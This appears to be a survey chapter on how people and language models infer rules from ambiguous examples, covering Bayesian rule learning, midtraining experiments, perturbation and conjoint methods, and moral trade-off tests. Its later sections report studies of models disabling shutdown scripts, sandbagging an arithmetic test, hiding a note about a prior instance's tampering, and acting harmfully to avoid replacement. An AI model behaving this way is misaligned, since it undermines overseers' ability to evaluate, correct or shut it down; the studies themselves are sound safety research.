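Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, applied this kind of test to people. They showed participants sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then asked about new cases. When the samples showed only people causing an outcome, they fit both a ban on causing it and a wider ban that also covers allowing it. According to Judgment Misguided's *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, participants applied the rule to new actions but not to failures to prevent the outcome, unless the samples included such failures.

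Nichols and colleagues explained this with the size principle: when two hypotheses both fit all the evidence, the one that covers fewer cases is more probable, other things being equal. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, give the formula for the probability of $n$ examples $D$ under a hypothesis $h$:

$$p(D\mid h)=\left[\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right]^n$$

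In their illustration, which they credit to Nichols and colleagues, someone rolls a die out of sight. The die has either four sides or ten, and the rolls are 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. Either die could produce this sequence, but the probability is $(1/4)^8$ with the four-sided die and $(1/10)^8$ with the ten-sided one, so the rolls favor the four-sided die by about 1,500 to 1. It would be a strange coincidence for a ten-sided die never to land above 4 in eight rolls.

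Likewise, the things a person does to cause an outcome are a subset of the things a person does or allows. In the argument that *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains, children mostly hear what they should or shouldn't do, and hardly ever that they mustn't let something happen. If a rule banned allowing an outcome as well as causing it, they would expect to hear about some omissions. Suppose a narrow ban, only on causing the outcome, covers half as many cases as this wider one. One violation that fits both bans then favors the narrow ban by 2 to 1, and four favor it by 16 to 1.

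Participants inferred a ban on doing from a single violation, which odds of 2 to 1 seem too weak to explain. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect a new rule to prohibit doing because most of the rules they know do. To test this, they first taught some participants three rules against producing an outcome and others three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that the next rule also prohibited allowing. In another study, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. Ayars and Nichols call this expectation an overhypothesis, a term they take from Goodman. Two people can therefore infer different rules from the same violation because of what they learned earlier, much as pretraining affected the reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

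In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) measured how far people depart from the formula. They showed 480 adults an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, some of whom wore ribbons. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each captioned "This is against the rule", and had to say whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking it. When the sampled group made up 20 percent of the island, 28 percent of participants said yes. This rose to 39 percent when the group made up half the island and 48 percent when it made up 80 percent. The size principle predicts an increase, but from much lower figures. With no prior preference between the rules, the formula gives the wider rule a probability of about 0.2 percent in the first condition and 29 percent in the last. Adults apparently began by expecting rules to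 apply to everyone. In a version with 120 children, those aged seven and eight responded to group size, while those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone whatever the group's size.

The formula also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the rule's violations. If a teacher shows only actions because omissions are hard to draw, the lack of omissions is not evidence that the rule permits them. Developers rarely collect verdicts by random sampling, so this assumption is doubtful for language models. Fine-tuning also often trains a model only to predict the verdict from the case. Broad and narrow rules that fit the data then predict the verdicts equally well. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a model will infer as narrow a ban as a person would.

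Judgment Misguided raises the different objection that moral rules have purposes. Someone who asks what a rule is for may extend it to omissions that defeat the same purpose, even if none of the examples included an omission. Considering the reason behind the examples could therefore lead someone to infer a different rule from the same examples. Researchers later tried something close to this with language models.

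### Knowing a feature without using it

The first language-model experiments of this kind used grammar. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In one of their tasks, every training sentence labeled 1 had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the". Sentences labeled 0 had neither property. A model could fit this data with either a linguistic rule about the verb or a surface rule about the word, so the test sentences had only one of the two properties. Warstadt and colleagues made 20 such tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features.

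They gave each model a linguistic bias score, the Matthews correlation between its answers and those the linguistic rule predicts. The score ranges from 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule to −1 for one that always follows the surface rule. On a balanced test where a model errs equally often in both directions, it equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy on the linguistic rule. They also included new kinds of sentences on which the two rules agree. If a model scores near zero and fails on these too, it is probably unable to handle the new sentences rather than mixing the rules.

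Warstadt and colleagues trained 12 models from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words of text, and compared them with the public RoBERTa, which was trained on an estimated 30 billion. Most of the 12 could learn each feature when the training data was unambiguous, although those with the least text failed on two of the linguistic features. But they generally followed the surface rule when the data was ambiguous. Only the public RoBERTa favored linguistic rules with any consistency, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. So showing that a model can represent the intended feature doesn't settle which rule it learned.

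The researchers then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 examples in a training set (0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent) with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on a billion words needed between 10 and 30 of these sentences to switch to the linguistic rule. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100, and those pretrained on a million never switched completely. This gives a finer measurement than the ambiguous test alone, because two models that both follow the surface rule can differ in how much evidence they need to switch.

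The preferences also depended on which two rules the models had to choose between. Models seldom chose a rule about sentence length over a linguistic one, but they strongly favored a rule about capital letters. A result for one pair of rules is therefore weak evidence about another pair.

Si and colleagues used the same design without any fine-tuning. They put 16 labeled examples in a prompt for GPT-3 and had it label a new one. In one prompt, the reviews labeled 1 were positive and about movies, and those labeled 0 were negative and about restaurants. GPT-3 overwhelmingly labeled new reviews by sentiment. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions tended to use the meaning. On toxic comments, neither version clearly used one feature more than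 the other.

Contradictory evidence had less effect here than in RoBERTa's fine-tuning. Si and colleagues changed half of the 16 examples so that they fit only the less usual rule, such as one about length or topic. On average, the instruction-trained version's accuracy on that rule rose from 30.5 to about 52 percent. Keeping the examples ambiguous but adding a stock explanation after each one, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark", raised it to about 64 percent. Changing the labels from 0 and 1 to meaningful words sometimes had the largest effect. When the less usual rule was about whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, naming the labels accordingly raised accuracy on that rule from 29 to 95 percent. When it was about sentence length, meaningful labels slightly lowered accuracy. This is a reason to choose the answer words in a moral test carefully. A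 prompt whose examples are labeled "honest" and "dishonest" may push a model toward a rule about deception that it wouldn't have followed with "permissible" and "wrong".

### The cheese experiment

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether the reasons a model is given beforehand can determine what it learns from ambiguous examples. They started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had no chat training. They trained each copy on generated documents explaining the same set of cheese preferences, which one set of documents attributed to valuing affordability and the other to pro-America values. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

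The copies also differed on topics other than cheese. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. They also tested copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations, and these showed the values less strongly. Because the cheese data was the same for both copies, studying it could not have revealed which value a copy had adopted.

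However, a model could like cheap paintings and also hold pro-America opinions, so a high score on one test is not evidence against the other value. A test that made the two values conflict would offer a choice between an expensive American product and a cheap import.

It is also unclear how much the models inferred from the cheese. Documents praising American culture might make a model more pro-America on their own. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for an effect of the combination. Let $T(d,c)$ be a model's score for a value, where $d$ shows whether it read the documents and $c$ whether it saw the cheese conversations. They calculated

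$$T(1,1)-T(0,1)-T(1,0)+T(0,0)$$

which is positive only if the documents and the conversations together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had an effect of 0.16 for pro-America values and none for affordability. Mistral's Nemo was the other way round, with 0.20 for affordability and almost nothing for America. The reproduction was approximate, as some of the original materials were not public, and each result came from a single training run. It suggests that Li and colleagues' tests can detect which value a model ended up with, but that the value often comes straight from the documents and not from the way the model interpreted the examples.

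### Charter or Coin

Baines and colleagues also designed a task called Dispatch, in which the two rules are exact and every answer favors one, the other or neither. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Under the Coin rule, it picks the crew with the lowest total price. Under the Charter rule, which never mentions money, a crew qualifies only if its skill at least matches the difficulty of the voyage, it has made fewer than three voyages this week, and it has any specialty the voyage needs. The model then picks the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages this year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals this quarter, and finally to the one with the lowest registry number.

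In one training example, a voyage has a difficulty of 4. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and the other four crews have 2 or 3, so the Charter picks Kest. Kest also has the lowest price, 405 coins, so Coin picks Kest too. The next lowest price is 510 coins, from a crew called Uvara. If Kest had charged 200 coins more, the Charter would still pick Kest but Coin would pick Uvara. Since the Charter's choice doesn't depend on price, the experimenters could turn an ambiguous case into a contested one by changing only the price.

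Baines and colleagues mainly used GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. After some general training in following instructions, they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 ambiguous examples, whose answers were a single line naming the crew, without a reason. They then tested each model on 3,000 contested decisions, using page layouts not seen in fine-tuning. In other runs, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with contested ones whose answers all favored the same rule.

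| Documents read | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favor Charter | 164 examples favor Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 92 / 5 | 13 / 82 |
| Unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 77 / 9 | 5 / 92 |
| Coin | 5 / 92 | 38 / 46 | 0 / 62 |

*Percentage of contested decisions that went to the Charter's crew / to the cheapest crew. The remainder went to another crew or were unreadable.*

With purely ambiguous examples, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew 90 percent of the time and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. The control model's choices were split, so the examples alone did not lead it firmly to either rule. The models rarely chose a third crew, which is good evidence that the two named rules explain most of their choices. A score like Si and colleagues' could not have shown this, because it allows only two answers.

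The 164 profit-favoring examples cut the Charter model's rate of choosing the Charter's crew from 90 to 13 percent. The 164 Charter-favoring examples cut the Coin model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 percent. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal in both directions, but the Coin model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's, at 46 to 38 percent. The documents about profit that the Coin model had read also kept some influence. After the same Charter-favoring examples, the control model chose the Charter's crew 77 percent of the time, about twice the Coin model's rate.

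Once the data includes 164 examples that favor profit, Coin fits all 8,192 examples and the Charter fits only 8,028. A learner looking for the rule with the fewest exceptions should choose Coin, so a switch of this kind isn't necessarily a failure of learning. But an investigator who knew what the model had read, and had looked through most of its examples, would have made the wrong prediction. A random sample of 50 examples would include none of those 164 about 36 percent of the time. Similarly, moving the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun levels had been enough to change what the agent pursued.

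The 2 percent threshold does not hold in every experiment. Baines and colleagues also repeated a more realistic experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing something harmful. A Qwen2.5 model trained on documents about accepting replacement, and fine-tuned only on examples that agreed with them, behaved harmfully 6 percent of the time. With 2 percent of the examples reversed, the rate was 31 percent, compared with 65 percent for a model that had not been trained on the documents. The rate returned to that of an ordinary Qwen2.5 only when 20 percent of the examples were reversed. A Qwen3 model changed more gradually and reached the rate of an ordinary Qwen3 only at 80 percent.

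The Dispatch figures come mostly from one training run per condition. Testing each model on 3,000 decisions gives a precise estimate for that model but doesn't show how much another run would differ. The main pattern recurred in two smaller models, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but the documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Dispatch is also a single, simple setting whose rules can be applied by a computer program, unlike most moral rules.

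### What an average rate can hide

A model that picks the Charter's crew in 13 percent of contested cases might do so at random, or it might do so when that crew costs little extra. In the main test, the Charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one on average, but the ratio varied, so Baines and colleagues fixed it at several values and measured the Charter model's choices at each. As the Charter's crew became more expensive, the rate hardly changed after purely ambiguous examples but fell sharply after the 164 profit-favoring examples. "Follows Coin" is therefore only a rough description of the second model, which still gives the Charter some weight when its crew costs little more than the cheapest one.

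The description "follows the Charter" can be equally rough. The Charter has seven clauses that can decide which crew gets the job, but Baines and colleagues designed the fine-tuning examples so that only five ever did. The other two, the weekly limit and the count of deferrals, never affected the outcome, so a rule consisting of the five clauses fitted the examples as well as the full Charter did. To give models the best chance of learning the full Charter, the contested examples all favored it. Models learned the five clauses almost perfectly whether or not they had read the documents. On cases decided by the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air made the Charter's choice 19 percent of the time without the documents and 53 percent with them. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the figures were 26 and 37 percent. Testing only the five clauses would have made these models appear to follow the full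 Charter.

Part of the improvement came from worked cases in the documents, in which a dispatcher applies a clause to particular crews. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the improvement shrank. Worked cases also helped in the basic test with ambiguous examples. In that test, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma chose the Charter's crew 22 percent of the time without any Charter documents, 65 percent after the usual ones and 37 percent after documents with no worked cases.

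In a second setting, fine-tuning made models less likely to use rules that its examples left out. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and gave models text describing eight of its peculiarities. The fine-tuning examples used four of these, such as ending every line with two semicolons, but never the other four, such as writing AND and OR in capitals. After 1,024 examples, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the first four rose from 76 to 91 percent in tests of each rule, while its use of the others fell from 75 to 50 percent. The models' success rate on ordinary programming problems would not have revealed this decline. It still rose, because the models worked around the features they were not using, for example by multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the language's own operator.

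### The same data with a different training method

All the Dispatch results so far come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task with a version of Gemma 4. The Charter and Coin still agreed on every training case, so following either rule earned the same reward. When the models answered without reasoning first, both the one that had read about the Charter and its control came to prefer the cheapest crew. Their rates of choosing the Charter's crew differed by only 8 percent, much less than after supervised fine-tuning.

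Letting the models reason in writing helped somewhat. With written reasoning, reading the documents made a moderate difference before reinforcement learning, and the difference shrank slightly during it. In its reasoning, the Charter model often used the Charter's criteria to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses or was disregarding them. Either way, a diagnosis of a model trained by one method may not hold for a model trained by the other, even with the same documents and cases.

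### Two models that talk alike

The two Charter versions of GLM-4.5-Air are useful for testing other methods of diagnosis. One was trained only on ambiguous examples, and the other was also trained on the 164 that favored profit. The contested cases show that the models follow different rules, so a good method should be able to tell them apart. Baines and colleagues tried several kinds of conversation. They gave both models a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each clause. They asked how the models would pick a crew and counted how many of the Charter's criteria came up. They also asked how to choose between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the models would apply the Charter's rules outside the invented world, and posed everyday choices between following a rule and making more money. In one, under a fairness policy, the next order should go to a supplier whose orders the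 user has canceled twice, but another supplier is cheaper.

The models did about equally well on the quiz, mentioned the Charter about equally often, and expressed about the same preference for rules over profit. But on the contested assignments, one chose the Charter's crew about seven times as often as the other.

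## Which features of a case change the model's verdict?

Baines and colleagues could turn an ambiguous Dispatch case into a contested one by changing a single price. A controlled change like this is called a perturbation. The investigator starts from a list of features rather than a list of rival rules, and measures how much the verdict depends on each feature. This can reveal a dependence that no candidate rule predicted.

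### One change at a time

The simplest perturbation changes one feature of a case, which produces a minimal pair. In case E, a neighbor gives a stalker a woman's real new address. In its partner, the neighbor gives the address to her sister. If a model forbids the first disclosure and allows the second, its verdict depends on who receives the address. R3 (no causing harm) predicts this pattern, while R1 (no false statements) and R2 (no causing false beliefs) allow both disclosures.

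Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so investigators run each version of a case many times and compare how often the model gives each verdict. With 100 runs of each version, a difference between 65 and 59 percent could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 7 points. Investigators can also edit a detail that no candidate rule mentions, such as the color of the neighbor's door, to estimate how much the rate changes when nothing relevant to the rules has changed.

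Minimal pairs can also show which features of a case change a model's actions. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers replaced the information about surveillance with routine content, the rate fell to zero.

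In another of their tests, DeepSeek R1 took a math evaluation and found a note in which a previous instance of itself said it had made the questions too easy, so that no one could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no 46.9 percent of the time. The rate was 7.4 percent when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead. The reason for tampering was the same in both versions, so an objection to weapons can't explain the gap. Aditya and Gerson also considered whether R1 simply trusted itself more than the developer, but its reasoning expressed doubt about the note at similar rates, 12.2 and 16.6 percent. They concluded that R1 was trying to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier conduct.

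### Features that matter only in combination

A minimal pair measures the effect of one feature with the rest of the case held fixed, and that effect may differ in another case. In a factorial design, the investigator tests every combination of the chosen features, as Fränken and colleagues did with their three features.

The funding email shows why this is worth the trouble. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed Kimi's behavior, with warnings in 59 percent of runs instead of 65. Aditya and Gerson then removed several other reasons for concern, and varied both the country and a cue that the company was misrepresenting its business:

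| | Misrepresentation cue present | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

*Share of runs in which Kimi K2.5 warned the investors, after the removal of several other motives.*

The country makes a difference of 5 points when the cue is present and 16 when it is absent. Removing only the cue has no visible effect. Either feature alone seems enough to produce some of the warnings, so an investigator who removed one at a time would have dismissed both.

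Factorial designs grow quickly, however. Nine yes-or-no features make 512 versions of a story.

### Varying everything at random

Conjoint experiments, which market researchers and political scientists use to study preferences, avoid the full grid by drawing each feature of each case at random. In the usual form, a respondent chooses between two profiles, such as two job applicants. The standard summary is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as

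$$\tau_{j\ell}=E_{A_{-j}}\big[\bar Y(\ell,A_{-j})-\bar Y(\ell_0,A_{-j})\big]$$

Here $j$ is the feature of interest, $\ell_0$ is its reference value and $\ell$ is the value to compare with it. $A_{-j}$ stands for all the other features, drawn from a distribution the experimenter chooses. For verdicts on single cases, $\bar Y$ is the probability that the model forbids the case. The AMCE is the average change in that probability when feature $j$ changes from $\ell_0$ to $\ell$ and the others stay fixed. If the features vary independently, we can estimate it by subtracting the share of cases the model forbids at $\ell_0$ from the share it forbids at $\ell$. Suppose a model judges 400 statements, of which half are false and, independently, half are harmful. If it forbids 150 of the 200 false ones and 50 of the 200 true ones, the AMCE of falsehood is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

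Very different rules can produce that number. The table gives the probability that each of three models forbids a statement.

| Statement | Forbids only harmful lies | Forbids anything false or harmful | Counts each feature as half a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False and harmless | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True and harmful | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| False and harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
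| **AMCE of falsehood** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **AMCE of harm** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first model would let a user tell harmless lies and the second would not, yet their AMCEs are identical. The AMCE also depends on the mix of cases. If 90 percent of the statements were harmful, the AMCE of falsehood would be 0.9 for the first model, 0.1 for the second and still 0.5 for the third. Calculating the effect of falsehood separately for harmful and harmless statements distinguishes all three.

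An AMCE can be zero for a feature that changes the verdict in every case. Suppose a model forbids lying to a friend who asks for the woman's address, but forbids telling a stalker the truth. Lying raises the chance of "forbid" from 0 to 1 when the friend asks and lowers it from 1 to 0 when the stalker asks. If each asks in half the cases, the two effects average to zero.

Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, found that researchers often mistakenly read an average marginal component effect (AMCE) near zero as proof that a feature doesn't matter. One survey had asked 1,396 Americans to choose between hypothetical immigrants. The original researchers found no significant difference in AMCE between Mexico and European countries, and concluded that there was little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. Ham and colleagues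 tested whether country affected choices in any way, including in combination with other features. Their test redraws the country at random many times, following the survey's original design, and checks whether the real assignments predict people's choices better than the redrawn ones. They found that respondents did distinguish Mexican from European immigrants.

All of this requires random assignment. *MoCa* (2023) calculated AMCEs for language models from moral and causal stories that researchers had written for earlier experiments, and acknowledges that its selection of stories could bias the estimates. The investigator should also decide in advance how many cases to run. Molitor and colleagues simulated a feature with no effect and checked for significance after every ten respondents. By the 2,500th respondent, about 35 percent of the simulations had shown a significant effect at least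 once, instead of the intended 5 percent. They propose wider confidence intervals that stay valid however often the investigator checks the results.

### The Moral Machine

The largest conjoint studies of language models use the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) applied the design to four models and excluded responses that did not choose one of the two outcomes.

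Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended it to 75 model configurations. Each judged up to 10,000 scenarios that varied nine factors: species, age, gender, social status, fitness, the number of characters, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. (Models that reason at length before answering got 5,000 scenarios.) The nine AMCEs form a model's preference vector $m$, and Takemoto measured its Euclidean distance from the human vector $h$:

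$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Larger models were generally closer to people. The distance was about 21 percent smaller for a model ten times the size, although size accounted for only half of the variation. Models with extended reasoning were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

A preference vector shows which factors influence a model's choices on average, in which direction and how strongly. It is also useful for comparing versions, since a rule inferred from one version may be wrong for the next. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) found that one release of Gemini 1.5 Flash favored passengers with an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.7, and the next favored pedestrians by the same amount. GPT-3.5's preference for people who obey the law fell from 0.7 in March 2023 to about zero in later versions.

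The vector gives much less information about how the factors combine. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 both for sparing humans over pets and for sparing the larger group, compared with about 0.6 for people. If species and number varied independently in every scenario, they would favor opposite groups half the time. The model could follow only one of them in those cases, so the two AMCEs could add up to at most 1. Two scores above 0.9 are therefore possible only if the factors seldom conflict in the scenarios, and the scores can't show whether GPT-4 would save one person or five dogs.

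Matching the human vector doesn't establish that a model follows a human rule either. In a choice between humans and pets, an AMCE of 0.6 means sparing the humans 80 percent of the time. A population can produce that figure if four-fifths of its members always spare humans and the rest never do. A single model with the same score must be answering inconsistently or using some condition that the average hides. The distance $D$ loses further information, because a model that overweights age can have the same $D$ as one that underweights species. Takemoto also notes that the human data comes mostly from Western countries and that the scenarios cover only life-and-death dilemmas.

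### A heavy weight or an absolute ban?

A model that forbids every lie in a test may treat lying as one bad thing among others, or it may follow R1 with no exceptions. To find out which, the investigator increases the benefit of lying step by step, from sparing a guest embarrassment to saving a friend's job, one life, and then a thousand lives. A large enough benefit should change the verdict if the model gives falsehood a finite weight, but no benefit will if the model treats R1 as an absolute ban.

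*Absolutist AI* (2023) gives a formal account of such a ban. An act gets two scores, one for how well it upholds duties and one for how much good it does. The agent chooses by the first score and uses the second only to break ties. The account rounds levels of risk, so a large benefit can justify a slightly greater chance of violating a duty, unless the increase crosses a threshold. A test with only a small risk of violation could make an absolutist look like an agent that weighs violations against benefits, so the investigator should include cases in which the violation is certain.

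Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, raised the stakes in a simple game. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, which it should maximize. Picking 3 also brings a momentary pain, which the researchers varied from 1 to 10. They ran each level 50 times and fitted a logistic curve to the probability of picking 3:

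$$P(\text{picks 3})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}$$

where $x$ is the intensity of the pain. The curve crosses 0.5 at $x=-\beta_0/\beta_1$, which is the switch point. Without any pain, all nine models picked 3 every time. As the pain increased, most of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched away from 3 past some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity.

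Keeling and colleagues say that those two models prioritized avoiding pain regardless of intensity. But picking 2 instead of 3 loses only one point, so the models may just have given very little weight to a point. Testing for a ban would require raising the reward for accepting the pain, perhaps to a million points. Even then, a model that never switched might do so at a reward higher than any tested.

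Verdicts may also reverse more than once. When Keeling and colleagues described the pain in words, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but resumed collecting them when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78 percent of runs at "extremely intense" and in 8 percent at "excruciating". Neither pattern fits a weighted trade-off or a ban, and both could be reactions to particular words. An investigator who tested only a mild and an extreme level would miss these reversals.

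Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied both sides of the conflict. They gave Qwen2.5-32B a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful, and paired many goals with many harms. The stakes ran from short delays up to 100 deaths. They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to place each on a scale. They then tested whether a sum of the two scores could predict the model's choice:

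$$D_{ij}\approx\alpha+\beta_G G_i+\beta_H H_j$$

$D_{ij}$ is the model's preference, in log-odds, for doing harm $j$ to keep goal $i$. $G_i$ is the importance of the goal and $H_j$ the severity of the harm. The sum of these two terms explained over half of the variation in conflicts that Jaipersaud and Creager had held out, which suggests that Qwen mostly weighs the goal's importance against the harm's severity. If the model followed an absolute ban on some harm, a more important goal would not change $D_{ij}$ for that harm. Qwen could still follow bans on a few harms, because the sum leaves some variation unexplained, and the result comes from one model answering with a single letter.

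When the same conflicts appeared in a simulated office mailbox, harmful actions were rarer. That might look like evidence of a ban, but Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{the model resolves the conflict})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{it does})$$

A model could choose harm in 5 percent of runs because it reaches a decision every time and nearly always refuses, or because it reaches a decision in only a tenth of its runs and chooses harm in half of those. In the mailbox, the low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision.

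A single rule, such as "do not kill unless it saves many more", can produce different verdicts as the numbers grow. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) examined over 600 trolley problems and found that advanced models tended to cite duties when the outcomes were balanced and consequences when they were lopsided. The paper interprets this as models adapting their moral framework to the situation, but the single rule would predict the same pattern. Changing the number of people saved by one at a time could locate the rule's threshold, much as Baines and colleagues raised the price of the Charter's crew in steps.

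### Shutdown resistance

A dispute over why some models resist being turned off centers on edits to a test case. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave models a series of easy math problems and told them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 trials, and sometimes even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. A model might do this because it values its own survival, or because it is trying to finish its task and is unsure which instruction takes priority.

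Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tries to distinguish between these explanations by changing the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to run a command to get each new problem. On the third call, it learned that the next call would shut down the machine. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it made that call immediately.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Compliance |
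|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

*Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.*

When Gemini failed to comply in the 84 percent version, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully. Google DeepMind's team concluded that unclear priorities explained the resistance better than a survival drive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

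Some of the increase from 84 to 100 percent may have come from telling the model how to comply, because the edit also instructed Gemini to keep requesting problems. This instruction was added because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict measure counted it as noncompliance.

Palisade's clarifications reduced resistance without eliminating it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own setup, it also found it less effective. The fullest results are in Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Clearer and stronger instructions affected how often models interfered, but some still did so up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey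 when the instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers use to set general rules. A missing instruction can't explain the 97 percent rate. But the results don't rule out unclear priorities as the explanation, because an order not to interfere leaves open what should happen to the unfinished task.

Critics who commented on Google DeepMind's post objected to the inference. They argued that a model may work out that staying on would help it reach its goal and still give more weight to an explicit order. The order would then stop the behavior but not the reasoning behind it, and the behavior could return in a situation that no instruction covers. A defender of the study replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task differs from seeking survival in general, and that the experiment gives evidence only of the first. The critics answered that this distinction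 is not very reassuring, because almost any goal gives a model the same reason to stay on.

The critics are right that the clarified instructions can't exclude a general drive. A model that gives survival a small weight and explicit orders a large one would comply 100 percent of the time, as would a model that gives survival no weight. Palisade had also found that telling models they would "never run again" increased resistance in every model it tested. This would fit a weak survival motive that only a clear instruction about priority overrides, although Palisade thought the models probably recognized the message as fiction. The last row of the table is better evidence against a general drive, because Gemini accepted the shutdown even with no unfinished task to protect, though it was still following an instruction. A stricter test would let the model choose between two equally good ways to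 finish the task, only one of which ends in shutdown.

### What else did the edit change?

Many edits change more than the investigator intends. For example, Fränken and colleagues switched harm from a side effect to a means. In a follow-up, Claude 2 also rated the agent as more likely to have intended the harm when it was a means. The switch therefore changes both the causal structure of the story and what the model concludes about the agent's mind, and the model's verdict might depend on either.

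Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, studied a test that DeepSeek R1 seemed to fail on purpose. According to the documentation, a model scoring above 50 percent in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. R1 scored 50 percent or less in 60.5 percent of runs, though it was capable of nearly 100 percent. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, because the prompt mentioned finding out whether the model could be deployed. Two sets of edits meant to clear up this confusion cut the rate of low scores to 6.5 and 4.2 percent. But one set labeled the passage about consequences as something models should ignore, and the other moved it into a log of old changes. Either set could have led R1 to give less weight to the consequences, as well as making the user's wishes clearer. The drop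 is therefore consistent with R1 having been confused about what the user wanted, but also with a wish to be deployed that the passage had been triggering.

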